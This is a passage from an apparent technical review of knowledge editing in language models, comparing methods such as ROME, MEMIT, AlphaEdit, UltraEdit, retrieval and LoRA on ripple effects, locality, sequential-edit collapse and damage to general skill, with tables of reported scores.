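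Text in the prompt can also override an edit. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the original answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 5.9 per cent of the time, down from 79.4. Even the unedited model chose it more often, at 14.0 per cent. Retrieval relies on the model following supplied text, so this is not a fault in itself. But it means that an outdated web page in the search results can bring back an answer that someone has already corrected in the weights.

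Gu and colleagues simulated facts that need repeated correction, such as the name of the prime minister, by editing in the right answers, replacing them with false ones and then restoring the right ones. With AlphaEdit, the model selected the current target 79.4 per cent of the time after the first round, 56.6 after the second and 56.8 after the third. With RLEdit, the rate fell from 41.9 to 8.4 per cent, then rose to 27.8. UltraEdit came closest to its first result, with 34.2 per cent against 37.3, but that first result was low.

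### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually changes others. When Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama as US head of state in January 2017, the answer to "Who is married to the US head of state?" changed from Michelle Obama to Melania Trump. A model edited to name Donald Trump as head of state should therefore also name Melania Trump as the spouse, and portability tests check whether it does.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) named such consequences "ripple effects" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and created a set of tests for them called RippleEdits. The question about the spouse combines the edit with a fact about the new head of state. Another kind of question refers to the edited subject indirectly, such as "Who is head of state of the country where the Grand Canyon is?" Some tests use another name for the subject, such as "the USA". Others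 apply a logical rule, so if the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, that brother must have Prince as a sibling. The last two kinds check what should stay the same, such as Prince's other siblings and his mother.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, MEND, ROME and MEMIT averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. These averages include easy questions that use another name for the subject, on which every method scored at least 86.8 per cent. Questions about the logical consequences of an edit were much harder, especially for well-known subjects, which have more facts attached to them. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on these questions for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the most challenging kind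 of ripple effect.

Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after edits with ROME. The model gave the original answer in 20.5 per cent of them, avoided answering in 45 per cent and gave a different wrong answer in the rest. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, scored 29 points higher than ROME on this model.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on questions that chain together two to four facts. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, then changed one or more of the facts. The unedited model answered 40.5 per cent of the chained questions. After edits with MEMIT, it could recall all the separate facts, old and new, in 91.3 per cent of the chains, but it answered only 7.0 per cent of the chained questions. With ROME, the figures were 84.6 and 7.4 per cent. GPT-J was not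 good at combining facts even before editing, but editing removed most of the ability it had. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised ROME's score on the chained questions to 19.9 per cent.

Multi-hop accuracy on a corrected version of this benchmark was still low in 2026. Jung and colleagues report 7.9 per cent for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 and 18.4 per cent for GLIME, the highest score of any method they tried. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* by changing how they asked the questions. Most earlier tests give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The spouse of the US head of state is", which it must complete with the answer straight away. Ye and colleagues asked the question as a user's message in a chat and let the model reply freely. Another model then scored each reply from 0 to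 100 for agreement with the new fact.

| Model | Unedited | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 3.4 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 5.0 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion weights) | 6.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

After edits with ROME, the judge gave 56.7 per cent of Qwen3.5's replies full marks and 24.2 per cent zero. In 81.3 per cent of the correct replies, the model wrote out the intermediate fact before the final answer, which probably explains much of the improvement. Once the reply contains "Donald Trump", the model only has to recall who his wife is, which the edit did not change. The results of step-by-step prompts for GPT-J are consistent with this explanation.

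These results are compatible with those of Jung and colleagues, who tested models after a long series of corrections. Ye and colleagues probably made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, because ROME and MEMIT break down under a long series of edits, yet both had at least 98.9 per cent success on the edited statements in the chat experiment. A current chat model can evidently use a single new fact in its reasoning, but there is much less evidence that it can still do so after a thousand corrections.

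### Which other answers should change?

Unlike the spouse question, many questions about an edit's consequences have no obvious right answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing therefore lacks a clear standard of success. Researchers often say that a model should stay logically consistent when it takes in a new fact. Philosophers call this belief revision, and after decades of debate they still disagree about how it should work.

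One difficulty is that a new fact may fit several states of the world. Suppose someone edits a model to accept that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit doesn't determine how probable it should now be that Obama is American. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one.

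Rational people can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence because their other beliefs differ. To judge whether an edited model has responded sensibly, a tester would have to know the model's other beliefs, which editing tests don't check. Editing methods also have to treat each new statement as true, because they are given no source for it. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would ask who said so.

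Even for modest facts, it can be hard to specify how a model's other beliefs should change. If biologists discover a new animal, the probability that it is venomous should depend on whether it is a vertebrate, but experts may disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It learned from many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts. If so, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. It is also unclear whether training on fixed text teaches a model how to revise a belief, so a few training steps towards a new answer may have little to do with revision.

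Ye and colleagues similarly conclude, from the mathematics, that an edit request, like fine-tuning on a single example, doesn't fully specify the model's other answers. Those answers then depend on details that nobody thought important. One such detail is the learning rate for the step that finds the new value, where many methods use the high rate from ROME and MEMIT. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.01 did more to stop MEMIT from repeating the new answer in the wrong places than a published variant designed for that purpose.

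Much of this difficulty disappears if the aim is narrower. Cohen and colleagues wrote explicit rules for 54 kinds of relation and tested only facts within two steps of the edit, where the expected answers are definite. Corrections of outdated answers are also easier to test because the new fact is true. A tester can look up the head of state's spouse instead of imagining a world in which Trump became head of state. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing with facts that changed after a model's training data ended, and one part of MQuAKE does this with 1,868 questions based on real changes between 2021 and 2023.

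Uncertain consequences also have a definite standard if the researcher controls the world. Hase and colleagues generated 204 million tokens of text about a partly invented one, in which, for example, a person's university makes some occupations more likely. They trained a model with 83 million weights on this text and calculated how an ideal reasoner would respond to each edit. For a person $s$ with university $u$ and occupation $o$, the calculation is

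$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_u p(o \mid u)\, p(u \mid s).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that an edited model gives a 95 per cent probability that someone attended university A and a 5 per cent probability that they attended B. If 60 per cent of A's graduates and 10 per cent of B's become politicians, the model should give a probability of $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.575$ that this person is a politician.

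Hase and colleagues edited the model with a small LoRA update, a form of fine-tuning that trains added matrices. The model learned the edited fact in every case. But when the edit changed the ideal reasoner's answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. The model was tiny and had not learned the meaning of "not" and "or" even before editing, so a larger one might do better. The experiment still counters the claim that nobody can say what the right reaction would be. In a world like this one, the ideal reasoner's answers define that reaction exactly, and the edited model clearly failed to match them.

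The narrower aim leaves some cases unresolved. A model that learns only that Andy Burnham is now prime minister can't work out who is in his cabinet. It should probably become less certain that the old ministers are still in office, but no benchmark described here tests for that.

### Did the other answers really stay the same?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that common locality tests barely detect the damage an edit does. Many of these tests compare the edited model's answers with a fixed reference answer, without checking the model's answers before the edit. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 zsRE locality questions to the unedited Llama 3, and its answers matched the reference only about 33 per cent of the time. On the other 67 per cent, the model still scored 37.6 per cent with teacher forcing, in which the test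 supplies the earlier words of the reference answer. Given "Massachusetts", for instance, a model can easily guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

CounterFact's test has a different weakness. For a neighbouring subject, it checks only whether the model assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one, so it can miss an edit that makes the model switch to a third answer.

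Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model before and after the edit. This is close to the formal definition of locality that Mitchell and colleagues gave in 2021. One version measures how often the most probable first token of the reply stays the same. To compare this measure with the usual scores, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 corrections with MEMIT and varied $\lambda$, which sets how strongly MEMIT protects existing knowledge. All scores are percentages.

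| $\lambda$ | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same first token | zsRE, usual score | zsRE, same first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (the normal setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

Reducing the protection ten-thousandfold hardly changed the usual scores, but the share of unchanged first tokens fell steadily. On zsRE, the edited model had a higher usual score than the unedited one at every level of protection. The two measures can also rank methods differently. On zsRE, AlphaEdit had a usual score of 45.3 per cent and MEMIT 43.3, but AlphaEdit kept the same first token on only 32.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 46.0 for MEMIT. RLEdit's usual score was 36.7 per cent, just below the unedited model's, although it kept the same first token on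 fewer than 2 per cent of the questions.

The new measure has the opposite bias and can exaggerate the damage. For example, a model that used to begin its replies with "The" may now begin with the name, which changes the first token but not the fact. Editing with short answers probably teaches this habit, which may be why the figures for zsRE look much worse than those for CounterFact. A fairer test would compare the meaning of the whole reply before and after the edit. Ye and colleagues do find wrong facts, not just new phrasing, on questions about the edited subject. After edits with MEMIT, the answer introduced by the edit was more probable than the right one on 70 to 75 per cent of questions about a different property of the same subject, as if a model edited to name Trump as US head of state also gave "Trump" as the country's capital.

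## What else breaks when a model is edited?

An edit that names a new British prime minister may also make the model name the wrong chancellor. It may undo a correction that the developer made a month earlier, or weaken general skills such as arithmetic and translation. Locality tests measure damage to other facts. Testers can repeat the questions from earlier edits to check that those edits have lasted, and use ordinary benchmarks to measure general skill. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

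Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported in 2024 that editing facts into a model one after another makes it forget, gradually at first and then suddenly. Gu, Xu and colleagues found that year that edits often made a model worse at reasoning and answering other questions. They proposed RECT, which sets the smallest entries of each weight change to zero. Liu and colleagues, whose formula unites ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, later tested RECT and three similar filters on a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. The filters delayed the model's collapse by only a few hundred edits.

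### When each method collapses

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models wrote their own answers, and another language model graded the answers. Its grades matched human grades in 96 per cent of 250 cases. The table shows the percentage of corrected zsRE questions that Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, got right as the number of sequential edits grew.

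| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

MEMIT shows how little warning there can be. It lost only a few points over the first 500 edits and everything by 1,000. AlphaEdit declined slowly and was the only weight editor in the study that still worked well on the corrected questions at the end. Its other scores were much lower:

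| Method, after all edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The locality score of 8.4 per cent should be compared with the unedited model's 14.3 per cent, because this test counts correct answers to unrelated questions. AlphaEdit therefore lowered the score by about two fifths. The damage was much clearer on a second collection, drawn from facts about popular Wikipedia subjects. Locality there fell from 30.2 to 1.3 per cent with AlphaEdit and to 28.4 with SCR, which leaves the weights alone and puts relevant corrections in the prompt.

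Ren and colleagues also checked how many replies to unrelated questions stayed the same word for word. After the full sequence of edits, the share was 1.3 per cent with AlphaEdit, 46 per cent with SCR and 100 per cent with GRACE. Tests for unchanged wording can exaggerate the damage, but this one shows that retrieval also has side effects.

AlphaEdit's results also depend heavily on its settings. In one comparison, a stronger penalty on large changes raised its reliability on zsRE from 37 to 67 per cent. It failed under sequential editing on Llama 2 and Mistral with both settings.

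Events that involve several facts, such as someone founding a company in Bergen and appointing its chief executive, were harder for the weight editors. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o split each event into separate facts for these editors, while SCR stored the original text. After all the edits, Llama 3.1 answered 14 per cent of the questions about the events with AlphaEdit and 53 per cent with SCR. Its score on unrelated questions fell from 57 to 20 per cent with AlphaEdit, but only to 51 per cent with SCR.

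With 1,000 stored corrections, SCR took about 1.75 seconds per question, roughly twice as long as a model edited with AlphaEdit. Its reliability also fell from 95 per cent with 100 corrections to 84 per cent with the full set, probably because a larger store contains more similar entries, making the right one harder to select.

Ren and colleagues gave the edited models the same retrieved text, to test whether retrieval wins only because it shows the model the answer. After 100 ROME edits, the model scored zero even with the right facts in its prompt, so it had lost the ability to use a text as well as some stored facts. With AlphaEdit and retrieval together, reliability after all the edits was 82 per cent, close to retrieval alone, but portability was 27 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the unedited model with retrieval. The edits evidently made it harder for the model to reason from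 text in its prompt.

The MEMIT figures from this experiment are odd. After 500 edits, the model scored zero when given retrieved text, although it had scored 71 per cent without it in the earlier test. Either the runs differed in some way, or the model could still repeat short answers but could no longer process a longer prompt.

### A model that reasons before it answers

Ren and colleagues repeated the zsRE test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. After sequential editing, AlphaEdit's reliability was 46 per cent and SCR's was 90 per cent.

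Some of the failures happened during the reasoning. One edit set the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert instead of Oedipus. The model began with "Dagobert?", then wrote an objection to that answer, called Eteocles a king of the Franks and settled on Clovis I. An edit makes a particular answer likely straight after the question, but a reasoning model then writes many more sentences, in which it can move away from that answer.

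General skill held up better, at least with AlphaEdit. The table gives the average score on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |

After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the model averaged 52.9 on three broader tests of science and general knowledge, compared with 54.2 before editing, and it could still do mathematics. Over a similar sequence of edits, its locality score on zsRE, which measures how well unrelated facts are preserved, fell from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent.

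### Can a small change be large where the signal is weak?

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. They ran 100,000 ordinary texts through a model and recorded the hidden states at a layer. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives a set of directions $u_k$ at right angles to one another, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$ that measures how much the hidden states vary along it. With $n$ texts, the typical size of the model's signal in direction $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the hidden state by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

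$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, the largest singular value is about 4,922 and the smallest about 0.0000385, so the typical signal is about 15.6 in the strongest direction and 0.00000012 in the weakest. A shift of 0.01 is negligible in the strongest direction, where $R_k$, the ratio of the shift to the typical signal, is 0.0006. In the weakest direction, the same shift is about 82,000 times the typical signal. If $T$ edits all push the same way, $R_k$ becomes $T$ times as large.

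This theory concerns weak directions in the output, so it does not directly apply to AlphaEdit, which deliberately uses directions in a layer's input along which existing facts have almost no component.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that a large $R_k$ is harmful. Later layers may barely respond to a shift of 0.01, however unusual it is. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning, and they describe their account as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". The calculation also assumes that each edit is small and that the directions don't change.

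The measurements give the theory less support than they first appear to. In most of the layers measured, a single edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME produced an $R_k$ above 1 in more than 99.9 per cent of directions. A model still works after one such edit, so an $R_k$ above 1 can't be what breaks it.

The average shifts in Llama 3.1 were also identical to two decimal places for all three methods in each of the five layers sampled from 10 to 30, but almost vanished in layer 31. Different weight changes should not have exactly the same effect. The agreement between the 2,000 strongest directions before and after editing was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. If damage accumulated with each edit, the agreement would not recover after the second. Some of what the study measured may therefore come from differences between the runs rather than the edits.

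Ren and colleagues also found that the reliability of MEMIT and ROME fell as $R_k$ rose, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86. Both quantities change as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, which is not statistically significant.

### Making a sequence of edits equal to one batch

Liu and colleagues look at the weights instead of the hidden states. MEMIT can write 10,000 facts in one batch but breaks down when it writes them one at a time. To find out what goes wrong between steps, they compare three ways of making sequential edits. The first ignores earlier edits. The second, used by AlphaEdit, adds the keys of earlier edits to those it protects. The third makes each step produce the same weights as a single batch of all the edits so far.

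A table with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the weight starts at 0, every key is 1, and every correction asks for an output of 1. Existing knowledge counts as one more pair, with key 1 and output 0. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds $1/2$ each time. An editor that protects earlier keys adds $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, because the number of keys it protects grows with each edit. The batch solution after $t$ corrections is a weight of $t/(t+1)$.

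| Corrections | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier keys | Matching the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

The total change grows linearly in the first case and logarithmically in the second, and stays below 1 in the third. Liu and colleagues prove upper limits that follow the same three patterns for full tables of weights. These limits describe the worst case, where every correction pushes in the same direction, as in the example, whereas real corrections partly cancel out.

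To match the batch, the editor keeps a running matrix $A_j$, which starts as $\lambda_2K_0K_0^\top$, the weighted record of existing keys. For a new key $k$ and value $v$, the rule, slightly rearranged, is

$$A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1 kk^\top, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1 (v - W_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The term $v - W_jk$ is the part of the correction that the current weights don't supply. In the example, the weight is 0.5 after one correction, so the second correction has only 0.5 left to supply. The rule adds a third of that, which gives $2/3$, the batch solution for two corrections. An editor that only protects earlier keys would add a third of the full correction and reach 0.83. The matrix $A_j$ stays the same size however many edits it covers, so the developer doesn't need to store all the old keys.

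Liu and colleagues applied this rule to MEMIT and made 10,000 corrections, one at a time, to Qwen3, a model with 8 billion weights. All scores are percentages.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected questions | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Rephrasings | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
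| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 83.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

The model retained both its earlier edits and its general skill well. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the overall size of the weights in the layer that changed most grew by a quarter. With the version of MEMIT that only protects earlier keys, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on the sentiment test fell sharply. Locality on CounterFact was poor, at 8.8 per cent. It was already only 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits, so most of any damage must have come early.

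The guarantee holds only if the editor computes every key and value on the original model, so the developer has to keep a copy of it. The match is exact only for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets. MEMIT's usual procedure makes later layers depend on earlier ones, so the result can differ from that of a batch edit. Rounding errors can also build up.

Matching the batch solution is also the wrong aim when a fact changes twice. If an editor has stored "Keir Starmer" under the key for the British prime minister and then adds "Andy Burnham" under the same key, the batch solution is a compromise between the two. To store only the new name, the developer would first have to subtract the old pair from the running totals, which is possible only if they kept that pair.

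### Normalising each correction

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied a different group of editors that survive long sequences, including RLEdit and UltraEdit. These editors work from gradients and share a step that Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. For each correction, the editor joins the layer's input and the gradient at its output into one list $z$. It then computes

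$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t},$$

entry by entry, where $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the corrections so far. A regression with a penalty on large changes turns the result into a weight update.

Subtracting the mean gradient removes whatever the corrections have in common, such as a push towards short answers. Suppose two corrections have gradients $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$. Their sum is $(10, 0)$, so the shared part would keep growing with every correction. Subtracting the mean, $(5, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which contain only what is specific to each correction.

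Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average size of the updates stays bounded and updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular, which slows the build-up. Ten thousand updates of size 1 add up to a change of size 10,000 if they all point the same way, but only 100 if they are all perpendicular to each other. The total still grows with the number of edits, whereas under batch-equivalent editing it stays below a fixed limit.

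They also found that edits worked better on a model that had already been edited, the opposite of what one would expect if each edit used up some capacity. Their explanation is that earlier edits give the editor better estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Their method, StableEdit, therefore starts with a few warm-up edits. It also adjusts for correlations between gradient entries.

The proof assumes that the true mean and spread of the gradients change less and less over time. As evidence, Ma and colleagues show that the editor's running estimates stabilize. This is a weak check, because a running average over thousands of corrections barely moves when a new batch arrives, even if the new gradients are quite different.

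One of their experiments also shows something different from what they conclude. They removed normalisation from StableEdit, made 20,000 corrections to Mistral and describe the result as a dramatic collapse. The score on corrected questions was 39.13 per cent, down from 78.90. However, the unedited model scores 39.14, and its other scores are also almost exactly the same, so the edits had hardly changed the model. In this case normalisation made the updates large enough to work, and the experiment gives little evidence of whether it prevents damage.

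The results from long runs of edits are more impressive. After 20,000 zsRE corrections to Llama 3 in batches of 100, StableEdit scored 90.6 per cent on the corrected questions, UltraEdit 90.1 and AlphaEdit 86.1. After 500,000 corrections from another collection, StableEdit still scored 72.4 per cent and UltraEdit 69.0. On five tests of language understanding, scores stayed largely stable through 30,000 edits with StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit, but fell rapidly with the other methods.

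### Skill can survive while other facts change

The newer methods UltraEdit, RLEdit and batch-equivalent editing can preserve a model's general skill and many earlier edits through thousands of corrections. These long runs answer part of the objection from Ren and colleagues, who conclude that weight editing consistently damages a model's core capabilities but didn't test these methods. The evidence on whether unrelated facts stay intact is much less reassuring.

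Ma and colleagues report that Llama 3's score on unrelated questions rose from 38.9 to 53.8 per cent after 500,000 corrections. This probably means only that the model had learned the expected style of answer, as with RLEdit's rising locality score on zsRE.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) compares the edited model's answers with its answers before editing, so the unedited model scores 100 by definition. It reports general capability separately, as the average over five tests, including mathematics and translation. The results below are for Llama 3 after 3,000 CounterFact corrections.

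| Method | Reliability | Locality | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.9 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

UltraEdit kept nearly all of the model's general capability but only 6.4 per cent of its answers about neighbouring subjects. A developer who ran only the usual benchmarks would conclude that the edits had done almost no harm. AlphaEdit preserved somewhat more of the neighbouring answers but lost more than half of the model's general capability, which it had kept through 100 edits in the mathematics test.

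KLOD is a form of fine-tuning that stops raising the probability of a new answer once it reaches 85 per cent. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. It kept far more neighbouring answers than the other methods, though fewer than half. The comparison slightly favours KLOD because it trained on all 3,000 corrections together, which a developer who receives corrections one at a time can't do.

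### Which facts suffer most?

Locality scores show how many other answers change but not which ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities to find out which. Each fact links a subject to an answer, as "capital of" links France to Paris. The paper calls a fact popular if many other facts in the network have the same answer. The United States is the most common answer. Popularity in this sense is only loosely related to public interest: its correlation with Wikipedia page views is 0.26.

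They updated the model with LoRA fine-tuning. To change the capital of France to Lyon, for example, they trained it on 150 versions of the question with the new answer, mixed with 500 other questions meant to keep the rest of its knowledge stable. They then tested facts one to five links away from the updated one. The flip rate was the share of facts the model had answered correctly before the update but got wrong afterward.

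The flip rate was 36 per cent over about 139,000 such tests on four models. It ranged from 21 per cent for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 to 52 per cent for the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones, even when the updated fact was itself rare. Updates to popular facts also tended to do more damage, but this was clear only in that Qwen3.5 model.

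Similar names explain little of this. The flip rate was 64 per cent when the two entities had nearly the same name, as with Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, but such pairs made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

The finding may be compatible with earlier work in which rare facts were the fragile ones, because that work tested how well models learn and retain rare facts, while Zhang and colleagues start from facts that a model already gets right. To explain the finding, they suggest that popular facts share more of the model's internal mechanisms with other facts. A simpler possible explanation is that a model gets many questions right by defaulting to a common answer such as "the United States", and an update that disturbs this default would change all of those answers at once.

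It is less certain that the errors spread from fact to fact, as the paper's title implies. In a separate set of runs on Qwen3.5, the flip rate was 94 per cent one link away from the update and 75 per cent five links away. In a network with hubs like the United States, five links can connect almost anything, so these updates may instead have damaged the model's factual recall in general. Zhang and colleagues included 50 unrelated questions to check for this but report no scores for them.

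Further tests on public datasets gave similar results. After 100 CounterFact updates, Qwen3.5 failed on 90 per cent of the tested facts it had previously got right, none of which shared an entity with the updates. The tests required exact matches, so some of these failures may be changes in how the model phrases its answers.

The proposed remedy is to rehearse popular facts during the update. The training loss becomes

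$$L = L_{\text{update}} + 0.1 \sum_{x \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of questions with popular answers from parts of the network that have no path to the tested facts. The second term penalises the model for changing its answers to these questions. The table shows flip rates in per cent with different choices of facts to rehearse.

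| Test | No rehearsal | Random facts | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact network, Qwen3.5 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5 | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 4 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3.5 | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE, Gemma 4 | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 6.2 |

Rehearsing popular facts worked best in every test, and even five of them helped on the fact network. Rare facts did better than random ones in three of the five tests, so the benefit doesn't simply rise with popularity. In the last row, rehearsing random facts nearly quadrupled the flip rate, which suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run. Most of the improvement on MQuAKE with Qwen3.5 came from rehearsing any facts at all.

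Zhang and colleagues tested only LoRA, applied to the attention layers, while ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change feed-forward layers, so popular facts may not be the most vulnerable under those methods. Rehearsal also preserves the model's old answers, even those that are no longer true. A developer who uses it to protect popular facts would first have to check that they are all still correct.

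## When is further training a better repair than editing?

Further training is the better repair when a developer has more corrections than an editor can safely apply, or when the new knowledge comes as documents rather than a list of facts. Retraining from scratch, the largest form, can change anything, including which sources the model learns from, but it costs the most. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Continued pre-training starts from the existing weights and continues next-token prediction on newly collected text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) updated the same Llama model this way with 6 billion tokens, about 2,500 times fewer, on one machine with eight graphics processors. Fine-tuning on corrections needs even less text, since half a million short questions and answers come to about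 7 million tokens.

LoRA makes fine-tuning cheaper by restricting the change. For a table of weights $W$, it trains two narrow tables, $B$ and $A$, and uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 4, $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, and together they contain 32,768 weights. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$, so that the model answers as fast as before, or keep $BA$ separate and remove it later to undo the update. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA saved memory but no time, because each training step still runs through the whole model.

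### Half a million real corrections

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared editing, retrieval and LoRA on a much longer list of corrections than earlier studies had used. Its dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 questions based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Many of the changes add old facts the database had lacked, such as Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor, so the dataset covers gaps in a model's knowledge as well as outdated answers.

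They split the questions into eight batches by date and used them to update five models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen. After each batch, they tested the models on the questions whose answers had been corrected, on rephrasings, and on versions written in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a philosopher. They also asked questions that combine two corrected facts and questions about similar facts that should not change.

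On Llama 2, the accuracy of the weight editors ROME, its variant R-ROME, and MEMIT fell to nearly zero within about 250 corrections. WISE, which writes corrections into a copy of some weights, performed about as well as retrieval for the first few hundred corrections but was no better than the unedited model after 10,000. Ren and colleagues found that MEMIT kept working beyond 500 edits on Llama 3.1, so the number of edits at which a method fails depends on the model and the test.

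The other methods got through all eight batches. The table averages their scores over the five models, in per cent.

| Method | Corrected questions | Rephrasings | In a character's voice | Two facts | Similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

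These scores probably include credit for partly correct answers, because a score of 45 per cent for fully correct answers doesn't fit with Thede and colleagues' report elsewhere that about 82 per cent of the questions were unsolved before any update. Scores on similar facts also rose with retrieval and merging, although the models weren't taught those facts. As with RLEdit, the models had probably learned the expected style of answer.

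Retrieval did best by a wide margin, but it took up to twice as long to answer. It was also weak on questions that need two facts. For example, a question may ask who makes the product that podcasts are named after, which requires knowing that the name comes from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, and the retriever found both facts in only 10 per cent of such cases. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models answered little better than they could with one.

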